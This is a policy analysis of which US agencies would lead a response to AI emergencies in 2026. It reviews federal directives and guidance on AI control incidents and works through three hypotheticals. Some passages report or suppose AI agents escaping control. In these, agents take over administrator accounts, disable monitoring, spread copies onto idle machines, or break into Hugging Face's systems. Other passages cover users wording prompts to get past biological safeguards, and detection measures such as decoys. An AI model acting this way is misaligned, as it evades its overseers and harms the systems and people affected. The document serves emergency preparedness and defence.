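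Other parts of the memorandum do not name a lead but would still affect a response. It directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partners may share intelligence about threats, test systems together and vet staff. If a model were stolen, the NSA might already know the developer's security team, which would save time. The memorandum does not make the NSA responsible for investigating the theft or helping other victims.

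The memorandum also directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Three days earlier, O'Brien had warned that shortages of specialised staff would hinder the response to a national security crisis involving AI, and that the government hires people and grants security clearances too slowly to fill those shortages during a crisis. He recommended a reserve of people who already had clearances. The memorandum lets the government use the reserve "as needed" but does not specify which official calls it up or which agency its members would work for.

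One provision could make source containment harder. If military missions depend on an AI system, agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to stop a supplier from cutting off the armed forces. But if a widely used model began causing harm while the military was also relying on it, the developer might want to switch off every copy at once. Even if the FBI or CISA agreed, the military's copy could require separate approval. The public text does not identify the official who would give it.

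### The unpublished testing framework

The voluntary framework for early access to models was due by 1 August. The White House has kept it secret, so most public information about it comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop*. According to them, companies saw a draft and sent back changes. In early August the White House presented the final text at a meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory.

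The final text included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The omission was notable because the Hugging Face breach, an incident of this kind, had happened only weeks earlier. But the agencies had designed the framework mainly for testing models, and the sources discussed only public reporting and did not rule out a confidential channel to the government.

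The sources said other basic questions were open, including how a developer should contact the government, who would review its model and what counts as a covered frontier model. One source said the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. A White House official told Axios that work with the industry to carry out the framework was continuing.

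Because the document is secret, the people who need it in an emergency may not have a copy, as with PPD-44. For example, a company's engineers might be looking for a federal contact in the middle of the night without it.

### The guidance of 16 October 2026

The October guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA is the most detailed federal document on what to do when an AI agent escapes its limits. The agencies wrote it particularly for unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards. According to National Law Review, the guidance sets out ten voluntary practices covering five stages of an incident.

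| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Limit what agents can reach; run drills; assess the risks before each training run or test |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserving evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Save model weights and logs; pause similar agents; revoke stolen credentials |
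| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Rebuild from clean copies; replay the incident to see if the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Working with affected parties; 9. Notifying the government; 10. Informing the public | Tell everyone whose systems the agent exploited; share timelines and transcripts |

The practices address several problems from the Hugging Face breach. For example, OpenAI had wiped and rebuilt compromised computers, but under the guidance developers should preserve what investigators will need. They should also look for other agents that may have joined in or escaped similarly.

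The developer carries out the response and decides when it is over. According to The Vanguard USA, an organisation should start or resume its work only if its own senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. No federal official has to approve the restart. The developer therefore still makes the decision, as OpenAI did on 7 July when it resumed its cyber tests after finding that agents had compromised one of its internal systems.

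Legally required cyber reports go to CISA. Voluntary AI-specific reports, which cover near-misses as well as incidents, go to CAISI and the NSA's centre. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agents did without permission and why, because a description of the compromised computers alone would not explain the failure.

The split makes some sense, since CISA can help victims while CAISI and the NSA know more about how models behave. But the guidance doesn't assign any of the three agencies to combine the reports, decide how serious the incident is or bring in other departments. If each agency received only some of the reports, it could take days for any of them to see that several incidents had a common cause.

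Voluntary reports may also arrive too late to help. The Mitiga executive noted in TechRadar that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach in May that involved its Gemini model. Lawyers writing for National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That would give companies a reason to follow them, but it would mostly affect lawsuits after an incident.

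### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, who had become Director of National Intelligence two months earlier, chairs it. The vice chairs are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

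Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members of the group, according to Hindustan Times. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government. The group reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The NSA and the Department of Health and Human Services also have representatives, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*.

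The White House published little about the group when announcing it, and details of the charter come from press reports. The group is to study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, water and biosecurity. It will work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, DHS and the Federal Trade Commission on recommendations for improving the government's response to new threats. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards.

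The Force has until February 2027, 120 days in all, to report to the President. According to Notizie.it, Wiles can then extend its mandate or hand its work to another body. So even if the Force has a role in emergencies, a governor could not be sure it would still exist by the spring.

The Super Intelligence Force's role is policy coordination. It is to bring departments together to study a problem and agree on recommendations over several months. The President's announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times's *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, told it to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. He also wanted it to coordinate the government's "engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). No published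 account gives the Force operational command, meaning the power to direct staff and equipment during an emergency.

"Engagement" is vague enough that a company might reasonably call the Force in a crisis. But El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that the announcement did not indicate what authority the group had. Nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies had signed in September.

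When it started work in mid-October, the Force told developers to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its charter includes the question of whether reporting should become a legal duty, so the Force presumably cannot impose one itself.

Clayton's one existing emergency role comes from PPD-41, under which his office leads intelligence support during a significant cyber incident, alongside the FBI and CISA. Chairing the Force does not give him command of either agency. The President could put him in charge during a crisis, and many officials would probably look to him for direction even without that appointment because he has access to the White House. That could repeat the problem of 2020, when some FEMA staff received orders from both their own agency and a White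 House task force.

The Force could recommend naming a lead agency. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the group would consider how to improve the federal response under existing legal authorities. Presidents can assign lead agencies for AI without a new law, as PPD-41 did for cyber incidents. Giving the lead agency power to order a company to stop a model might require new legislation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

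### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department created its own AI task force through a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Attorney General Todd Blanche or officials he chooses will lead it, and the FBI has a representative on it. The task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

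One function of the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force is to sort out overlapping investigations, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This could prevent confusion if AI agents broke into companies in different states and several US attorneys opened investigations. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation and before they bring charges, unless there is an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence.

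The memo has authority only within the Justice Department, and it mainly concerns misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and companies that break the law. Prosecutors may have little to coordinate in a control incident without a culprit. As of early December 2026, no later public statement from the Justice Department or anyone else in the federal government had settled who would lead the whole response.

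### The assignments compared with the agencies' capacity

The table covers the main public assignments. Every "yes" for any part of a response comes from PPD-41, which applies only to cyber incidents.

| Agency | AI task | Source | Leads a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Directives for civilian networks; receives cyber reports | Order 14409; October guidance | Yes, for asset response under PPD-41 |
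| Justice Department and FBI | Prosecutes AI-assisted hacking; coordinates AI cases | Order 14409; Justice memo | Yes, for threat response under PPD-41 |
| Treasury | Clearinghouse for software flaws | Order 14409 | No |
| NSA | Designates covered frontier models; works with developers; receives voluntary reports | Order 14409; NSPM-11; October guidance | No |
| NIST and CAISI | Standards for incident response; receives voluntary reports | AI Action Plan; October guidance | No |
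| ONCD | Advises on most of the order's tasks | Order 14409 | No |
| Office of Personnel Management | Reserve of outside experts | NSPM-11 | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Recommendations and a report | Press accounts of its charter | No role announced |

CISA has the clearest operational job but has lost much of the staff it would need to do it. By June 2026 the administration had cut the agency's workforce by about a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. CISA was on its third acting director and had not had a Senate-confirmed director since President Trump returned to office. The White House had also proposed cutting the agency's budget by another $700 million.

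In September, Geller reported that CISA was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies, but new staff need time to learn the work. A response also depends on people at other agencies and companies knowing whom to call, and they lose those contacts when experienced officials leave.

The Treasury has gained influence on AI faster than it has built the staff to use it. It had little role in AI policy before Mythos. Its cybersecurity office has useful experience sharing threat information with banks and coordinating responses to financial-sector incidents. But Horizon found little public information about which Treasury offices would handle the new AI work or how many people they had. The Congressional Research Service noted that the department had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Brennan Center doubts that the Treasury has the expertise to lead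 a response across the whole government.

ONCD looks like a natural coordinator because Congress created it to oversee cyber policy across agencies. But the President's budget gives it 85 full-time staff and cuts its funding by $3 million. It also has few powers of its own, and the director's influence depends mostly on the President's confidence.

It was unclear in spring 2026 whether ONCD's director, Sean Cairncross, was leading the work on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent pressed for action because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. The President withdrew the May order without giving either man advance notice. Several sources then expected Cairncross to lead the next steps, although some officials and people in the industry doubted that he had the expertise. Horizon gives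 ONCD more credit and says the office reportedly wrote much of the order. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the dispute was about policy, so neither establishes who would have led in an emergency.

The role of the National Security Council, whose committees settle disputes under PPD-41, is also uncertain. Horizon noted that reporting on Order 14409 suggested the council's cyber staff had not been central to writing it. Marco Rubio was serving as both Secretary of State and national security adviser. The officials who knew the AI companies best in 2026 would therefore not necessarily chair the meetings in a crisis.

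The NSA has some of the government's best technical staff and has avoided deep cuts, though in 2025 it lost senior leaders in what the Brennan Center called a politically motivated purge. Its work on model testing has caused disagreement. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models and asked the government to give CAISI a larger role.

CAISI's position has changed several times. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and experience in testing their models, but Order 14409 gave NIST only an advisory role, and NSPM-11 did not mention the Commerce Department. Some reports in June suggested that CAISI's testing work might move to the NSA. By October CAISI had a new name and had developed the incident guidance with the NSA and CISA. Under that guidance, developers would send their voluntary reports to CAISI. A company that followed the guidance would give CAISI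 some of the most useful information about an incident, but CAISI would have no authority to coordinate what other agencies did with that information.

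## Who would lead today: three AI incidents under the rules in force

No AI emergency has yet forced a President to choose a lead agency in public, so invented cases are the best available test of the rules. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, worked through a loss of control, a theft of model weights and a biological weapon. Three similar hypothetical incidents, adapted to the rules of early December 2026, each raise the same questions:

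- Does the event meet PPD-41's definition of a significant cyber incident?
- Which other federal plan applies?
- Who leads each kind of work?
- Who could legally order the developer to stop or isolate the system?
- Who would settle a dispute between agencies?

### Hypothetical incident 1: a foreign state steals a model's weights

A foreign intelligence service recruits an employee of an American AI developer. Over a weekend the employee copies the weights of an unreleased model to a server abroad. The model is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer notices the transfer four days later and calls the FBI.

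This is a cyber incident under PPD-41 because the theft compromises the confidentiality of information on the developer's computers. It would probably also count as significant, since a rival state now has a better tool for attacking American networks. Officials might hesitate to call it significant if the stolen model were only slightly better than models anyone can download.

No federal plan other than the directive would govern the response at this stage. The National Response Framework would matter if the thieves used the model to cause physical damage, for example to a power grid.

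The agencies that PPD-41 names therefore lead the response. The FBI investigates the employee and the foreign service, CISA helps the developer secure its systems and looks for the same weakness at other developers, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles what the government knows.

The FBI would have trouble dealing with the copy abroad. PPD-41 makes the bureau the lead for disrupting whoever caused an incident, but the bureau cannot order US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in cyberspace, to attack a foreign server. The White House would make that decision. Even a successful attack might miss other copies. Wasil and colleagues concluded that the government has few options once weights have spread, and that it should focus most of its preparation on preventing the theft.

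The developer's own copy is not causing the harm, so nobody urgently needs to switch it off. Officials might still want the company to lock down its data centre. CISA could advise the company but not order it to act, because its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. The Commerce Department could require a licence before any foreign national gets access to the weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that weights are the part of an AI system that export controls fit best. But a licence requirement would have little effect on an American employee working for a foreign service.

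If the FBI wanted to keep the theft quiet while it watched the employee's contacts, and CISA wanted to warn other developers immediately, the two agencies could take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, and then up through the National Security Council's committees to the President. The written procedure is clear, but it is uncertain who now chairs the group.

### Hypothetical incident 2: a group uses a model to prepare a biological attack

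Four people in the United States use a commercial AI model to help them produce a dangerous pathogen. They word their questions in ways that get past its safeguards. The developer's staff eventually spot the conversations and report them to the FBI. By then one member of the group is in hospital, and two of his neighbours have similar symptoms.

This probably falls outside PPD-41. The group has endangered people, but the model, the developer's network and the information on it all remain intact. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the directive's definition of a cyber incident can include a vulnerability in "internal controls", and a safeguard that users can bypass with prompts might qualify. That argument could bring CISA into the response, but a cyber agency still would not be a sensible lead for an outbreak of disease. If the group had hacked into the developer to get the model, PPD-41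 would cover the hacking but not the disease.

The main plan is the Biological Incident Annex, a supplement to the federal government's general plans for disaster response and recovery. It covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks. For an attack, the work divides along lines that the annex did not create and cannot override:

- HSPD-5, the 2003 directive on domestic incidents, gives the Attorney General lead responsibility for criminal investigations of terrorist acts and threats inside the country. The Attorney General generally acts through the FBI.
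- The Public Health Service Act puts the Secretary of Health and Human Services in charge of the federal public health and medical response.

A new edition of the annex could change how the two departments work together, but each would keep its role unless the President or Congress changed the underlying rules.

Before anyone fell ill, the FBI would do most of the work, with health officials advising on the pathogen. Once patients appeared, HHS would have to find out who was exposed, tell doctors what to look for and arrange treatment, while the FBI would still need to find accomplices and any remaining material. Both would need the same patient samples, the FBI as evidence and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to identify the disease. The FBI might want to delay a public announcement until it had made arrests, while HHS might want to warn hospitals within the hour, and neither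 department could overrule the other.

If the disease spread widely, FEMA would probably also become involved. The President could declare an emergency under the Stafford Act, as in March 2020, and could again move the overall lead from HHS to FEMA.

None of these arrangements covers the model. While the FBI looks for the group, someone has to find out how much the model helped and whether other users have found the same way past its safeguards, and decide whether to keep it online. Horizon lists agencies that could help with the technical questions. CAISI has a mandate to lead evaluations of AI capabilities that affect national security, including in biology, and the government's three nuclear weapons laboratories have deep expertise in biological weapons. None of them has a published assignment to take charge of the model during an attack.

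The developer can close the group's accounts on its own authority, and the FBI can seek a warrant for their conversations. Taking the model away from everyone is harder. HHS has no evident power over an AI company's product. The Commerce Department has a better claim. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that export-control law lets the department tell a company privately that an activity needs a licence if it may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. But export controls apply to foreign countries and foreign nationals, so if the four people were American citizens, an order would not legally bar them from using the model. They might still lose access in practice, since a similar order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer.

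If the developer had published the model's weights, as in the biological scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, it could not withdraw the model even if it were willing, because people would already have copies on their own computers.

A dispute between the FBI and HHS would go to the White House, probably through the National Security Council's groups for counterterrorism and domestic resilience instead of the Cyber Response Group. HSPD-5 makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the default coordinator, but only the President could make the Attorney General and the health secretary accept a decision.

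### Hypothetical incident 3: agents escape control inside the developer's own data centre

A developer is testing several hundred copies of an unreleased model. The copies stop doing the assigned task, take over administrator accounts, disable part of the monitoring system and start more copies of themselves on idle machines. As far as anyone can tell, they have not reached any computer outside the company. The developer's executives shut down some of the machines but leave others running, because they believe those are isolated and do not want to lose an expensive training run. A worried engineer calls CISA.

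Unlike the breach of Hugging Face, this incident has no outside victim yet. It still looks like a cyber incident, because the agents have compromised the integrity of the developer's computers, and PPD-41 has no exception for damage by a company's own software.

It is much less clear whether the incident is a significant one. Officials would have to judge that harm to the country was *likely*, which depends on whether the agents could get out and what they would do afterwards. Most of the evidence would come from executives who think the problem is under control. Governments also have no agreed standard to apply. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there is no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

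The October 2026 guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA fits the event better, since this is a control incident under the guidance's definition. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend that developers write shutdown policies covering unintended activity, failed controls and tampering with monitors, all of which have happened here. But the guidance is voluntary, so it does not require the executives to shut down the machines. HSPD-5 might also apply once several departments became involved, though it would give the Secretary of Homeland Security no new power over the company.

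If officials did call the incident significant, the PPD-41 leads would take their usual roles. The FBI could investigate, but there may be no culprit. CISA could help the developer secure its computers and warn companies with similar systems. Neither role clearly includes deciding that the remaining agents must stop. The FBI could claim that power under the part of threat response that covers mitigating "the immediate threat", but that would stretch a phrase the White House wrote with human attackers in mind.

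Under PPD-41, the government usually defers to the victim, which makes this harder. Deference makes sense when criminals have attacked a hospital, but here the affected company also operates the agents. Deferring to it would leave the main decision with the executives who want to keep the machines running.

The agencies that know most about the model might not take part in the response either. In August 2026 KEYT carried a CNN report that CAISI had been told not to communicate with the public or even attend interagency meetings. Some officials wanted the NSA to test advanced models instead, while others said only CAISI had the right staff. CAISI was working with both the NSA and CISA by October, so the restriction may have ended. If it had still applied during an emergency, CISA would have received the engineer's call but could not have met with CAISI, which knew how the model behaved.

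A dispute would go to the Cyber Response Group if the agencies agreed that this was a significant cyber incident. If they disagreed, they would first have to settle which procedure to use. The White House has no separate procedure for AI emergencies. Horizon notes that June's executive order on AI security gives the National Security Council no role, and describes power in the White House as "somewhat informal". The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, has been central to decisions about AI security, so a company or department might go straight to her.

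### What the government could compel the developer to do

The executives in the third case are the hardest to deal with because they have not agreed to stop. Several existing powers could apply to them, though Congress did not write any of those powers for this purpose.

**Export controls.** When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

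The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this, and Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, said a trusted company had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

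Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In return, Anthropic promised to look actively for security risks and to work with the government on procedures for releasing models.

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown call it novel to treat access to a model as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn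 the order.

A similar order would do less in the hypothetical control incident. The June order worked because Anthropic could not separate foreign customers from American ones. An unreleased model has no customers, and the developer knows which of its employees are foreign nationals, so it could remove them from the project and let American staff keep the agents running. Rozenshtein pointed out in June that a control on weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. An export order would also not stop an agent from copying itself abroad, because the agent could ignore the licence requirement.

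**The Defense Production Act.** This law dates from the Korean War and lets the President direct private industry in the interests of national defence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed how it might apply to AI after the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes several powers:

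- The government can put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. This power is well established, and agencies use it regularly.
- It can require a company to accept a contract. It is disputed whether the contract can be for something the company does not normally supply.
- It can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. The government has barely used this since the Korean War.
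- It can demand information. President Biden used this power to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, under an order that the government has since rescinded.

The information power would be useful in the hypothetical incident because officials need to know what the agents are doing. Priority orders could get responders computing capacity or help from a security firm. Neither would stop the agents. To do that, the President might use the allocation power to reserve the whole data centre for national defence, leaving no machines for the agents to run on. This argument is untested, and courts have been sceptical when officials claim very broad powers under unclear laws.

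But the government might not have to win in court. Disobeying an order under the Act is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Even a two-day shutdown could be enough to contain the agents.

The Act's main powers may also be about to lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) said they would expire on 30 September 2026. A draft spending bill published in August by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would extend them to 11 December. Congress passed a spending law that runs until the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it probably included the extension. After that date, a President could not use the allocation power unless Congress renewed it.

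**Emergency economic powers.** The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the more promising existing laws for overseeing advanced AI. The President can use the Act after declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The government can then freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

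This suits the stolen weights well, because the President could freeze the assets of the people behind the theft and penalise foreign companies that rented them computers. It is a poor fit for the control incident, where the agents, the data centre and the developer are all American. Foreign investors or suppliers might provide a foreign connection, but their involvement would not make the threat itself foreign. The Supreme Court's decision against the main part of President Trump's emergency tariffs makes a very broad reading of the law riskier.

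**The courts.** The FBI would need a warrant to seize the computers, and one would be hard to get because of the same lack of intent that complicated the Hugging Face case. In 2015 and 2016, the Justice Department sought Apple's help in unlocking iPhones under the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of cases already before them. A New York magistrate judge refused in one of those cases. An order to turn machines off would demand less of a company than writing new software, but the government would still need an underlying case.

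The government's most practical option is to ask the company to cooperate. In late June, another developer agreed to release its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Companies that depend on federal contracts or goodwill have good reason to agree, and few executives would want to be responsible for refusing if the agents later escaped. But Anthropic, by Sacks's account, refused a request that month, and it took an order to change the outcome.

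### Where each case has a lead

| Question | Theft of weights | Biological attack | Agents out of control in a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant under PPD-41? | Probably | Probably not | Disputed |
| Other plan | None needed at first | Biological Incident Annex; HSPD-5 | Voluntary October guidance; possibly HSPD-5 |
| Who leads? | FBI, CISA and the Director of National Intelligence's office, each for its own work | FBI for the investigation, HHS for the medical response; nobody for the model | The PPD-41 leads if officials call it significant; nobody for source containment |
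| Who could order the developer to act? | Commerce could limit foreign access to the weights | Commerce, on weak grounds if the suspects are American | Nobody clearly; the President might try the Defense Production Act |
| Who settles disputes? | Cyber Response Group, then higher committees | White House committees, then the President | Unclear until officials agree on what kind of incident it is |

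These results can be read as showing that leadership is largely settled for theft, divided for misuse and unassigned for source containment. The reading holds up well for theft, because the government would not have to decide during the emergency who investigates or who helps the developer. Agencies might still disagree about what to do with the copy abroad, and CISA has lost many of the people it would need, but neither problem means that the response lacks a lead.

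"Divided" is accurate for the biological attack but not for misuse in general. If the same group had used the model to break into banks, PPD-41 would apply and the leads would be much the same as for the theft. The split between the FBI and HHS predates advanced AI and exists because catching attackers and treating patients take different skills and legal powers. It can cause friction without leaving either job undone, but no one is in charge of dealing with the model.

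Source containment is unassigned in a stronger sense, because no agency has the job of deciding when a developer's system must stop, and no law clearly gives an agency the power to enforce that decision on a model running inside an American company. Naming a lead would settle who decides, but it would not settle whether the decision could be enforced.

### The case for leaving the choice to the White House

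A defender of the current rules could reply that the President does not need a standing lead for AI, because he can name one in minutes, without Congress, once he knows what kind of emergency it is. The White House did roughly this after the attack on Colonial Pipeline in 2021, when it chose the Energy Department to lead because fuel had become the main worry. An agency named years earlier might have been the wrong one. A lead named in advance for AI could also prove to be the wrong one, because responsibilities have moved quickly. Horizon points out that few people would have predicted at the start of 2026 that the Treasury would become so prominent.

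PPD-41 may also be broader than the third case suggests. Every AI model runs on computers, and the directive covers imminent dangers as well as harm already done. A Cyber UCG could include CAISI, the Commerce Department or anyone else needed. If officials thought agents were about to escape, they could call the incident significant and start responding. With the June order, the government also got two models switched off in an evening without a new law or a designated lead.

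This is a good answer for the theft and a reasonable one for the biological attack, where the President might well want to choose between HHS and FEMA once he knew how far the disease had spread. It is weaker for source containment. The White House took three days to name a lead after the Colonial attack, as long as OpenAI's agents spent inside Hugging Face. In June the government was dealing with a product already on sale and had a specific complaint from another company. In the hypothetical control incident, the government would start with one engineer's phone call and a developer that disputed her account.

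PPD-41 is broad enough to get the right agencies into a meeting, but they would still have to decide whether the AI agents must stop, then find a law that let them require it. The President could put an official in charge the same day, but that official would have no clearer power over the company than the agencies already had. Unless a classified order has already settled this, it is unresolved who would lead source containment, and a developer that refused to cooperate could keep its system running while government lawyers worked out what the government could order it to do.

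## Proposals for naming a lead

Most published proposals on AI emergencies aim to get information to the government sooner and prepare officials to use it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the fullest sets of proposals, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, in November 2025. It recommends joint exercises, closer links between agencies and companies, and a way to review incidents afterwards, among other measures, but none of its recommendations puts one agency in charge of the response.

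A few designs come closer to naming a lead. The hardest of the three hypothetical cases is a good test of them. In that case, agents have taken over part of a developer's data centre, the executives want to leave some machines running, and a worried engineer has called CISA.

### A containment lead under PPD-41

The smallest change would be for the President to amend PPD-41 to make source containment a line of effort with its own lead, alongside threat response, asset response and intelligence support. This design is an illustration, not a published proposal. The Commerce Department would be a reasonable lead because it houses CAISI, which tests models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

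The amendment would have to change two other rules. The first currently lets officials call an incident significant only if they judge that it is likely to harm the country. A control incident could instead qualify whenever the agents might plausibly escape the operator's systems. The second rule is that responders generally defer to the victim, and it would need an exception for a company that operates the system causing the harm.

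On the first day, CISA would pass the engineer's call to the FBI and Commerce, and any two of the three could ask for a Cyber UCG. The FBI would ask the company to keep its logs, and CISA would warn developers with similar systems. Commerce would try to find out whether the agents could copy the model's weights or run the model where nobody was monitoring it. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the federal guidance of October 2026 describes both as particularly concerning ways for an agent to persist. If either was possible, Commerce would recommend a full shutdown.

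The executives could still refuse. Naming a lead that has no power to overrule them might falsely assure everyone else that somebody was handling the incident. A governor who read the amended directive, for example, might believe that Commerce could stop the agents, when it could only ask the executives to do so. HHS had the same problem before COVID-19 as the planned lead for a pandemic. A containment lead would still be useful, since it could draft orders and legal arguments before an incident and would know whose job it was to take a refusal to the White House.

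Congress could answer this objection with a narrow new power, which would do so better than any change to a presidential directive. The power might be modelled on the emergency directives that CISA issues to civilian agencies. Those directives can require action within hours, but CNAS notes that they must use "the least intrusive means possible" for the "shortest period practicable". An order to a private developer could carry the same limits, with quick review by a judge.

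### One agency for the whole response

CNAS wants the government to designate CAISI as its "interagency lead for AI risks", but the role it describes is mostly technical. CAISI would evaluate models, work with developers and advise other agencies, whose expertise it would "complement, rather than replace". In the data centre case, CAISI could tell the FBI and CISA what the model was capable of and which containment measures it might defeat, but CNAS does not propose that CAISI direct either agency.

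CAISI would need to grow a great deal even for this. CNAS recommended a budget of $59.2 million a year and a staff of 100, including:

- 35 experts on particular subjects, such as cyber operations, biology and foreign influence;
- 20 scientists to evaluate models;
- 10 information security specialists;
- 10 people to deal with companies, other agencies and foreign governments.

The plan has no separate team for emergency operations. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (CNAS, July 2026) put CAISI's annual funding at roughly $10 million, compared with about $88 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. With that budget, CAISI could advise on a response but would struggle to run one around the clock for weeks.

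CISA and the NSA are the other obvious candidates. Giving either of them the whole response is again an illustration, not a published proposal.

CISA has the most relevant experience of working with victims. In June 2024 its partnership with industry ran a tabletop exercise for AI incidents, in which participants including the FBI, the NSA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir talked through a simulated emergency. A second exercise followed that September. If CISA led the whole response, the engineer's call would already have reached the right agency. CISA would still need CAISI's knowledge of the model, and it has no more power than Commerce to make the executives shut the model down. It has also lost many of its experienced staff.

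The NSA has stronger technical staff and can order protective measures on national security systems, such as those the military and intelligence agencies use. It might already know the model from classified tests. But an intelligence agency could be a poor lead for a civilian emergency. Governors, hospital managers and most company engineers would need to know what was happening, but they do not have security clearances. CNAS warns that strict rules on who may see classified information can make officials share too little, and cites agencies' failure to combine what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some companies would also hesitate to give a spy agency broad access to their systems.

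The same objection applies to the Director of National Intelligence, whom President Trump chose to chair the Super Intelligence Force, though it is weaker for his present job of coordinating policy. Fortune reported that the Force is to reach out to consumers and religious groups as well as AI companies, so the President evidently wants it to have a public role. An intelligence chief can fill that role without directing an emergency. The NSA could likewise give a civilian lead technical help without becoming the lead, as it did when it wrote the October guidance with CISA and CAISI.

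Any single agency would be a poor choice for some incidents. For example, none of these three should run the response to a disease outbreak, even if the attackers used an AI model to make the pathogen.

### A lead in the White House

CNAS also recommends a permanent working group on AI and national security. The Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council would lead it together, with CAISI and the national security agencies taking part. Its model is the Cyber Response Group, which meets regularly between emergencies and so can settle some disagreements before an incident begins.

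The group would write policy playbooks for different AI risks, listing the legal powers the government could use and explaining how to get a decision to senior officials. Some material could be classified. CNAS distinguishes these playbooks from CISA's incident response playbooks, which it wants the agencies to update with help from AI companies. It also wants the updated CISA playbooks to define "AI incident" so that agencies do not have to argue about the term during an incident.

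On the first day of the data centre incident, the group could tell the President which powers might apply to the company and what each would require. If officials had to start researching the Defense Production Act after the engineer called, the agents might have hours or days to spread. The group could also settle a dispute between the FBI and CISA faster than the two agencies could by themselves.

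One weakness of this arrangement is that two offices would lead the group, and CNAS does not propose giving either the final word. A simpler version, again an illustration, would name one White House official in advance, such as the National Cyber Director or a deputy national security adviser. Anne Neuberger had roughly this role after the SolarWinds intrusion, but two senior senators did not know she had it. Publishing the designation would at least prevent that kind of confusion.

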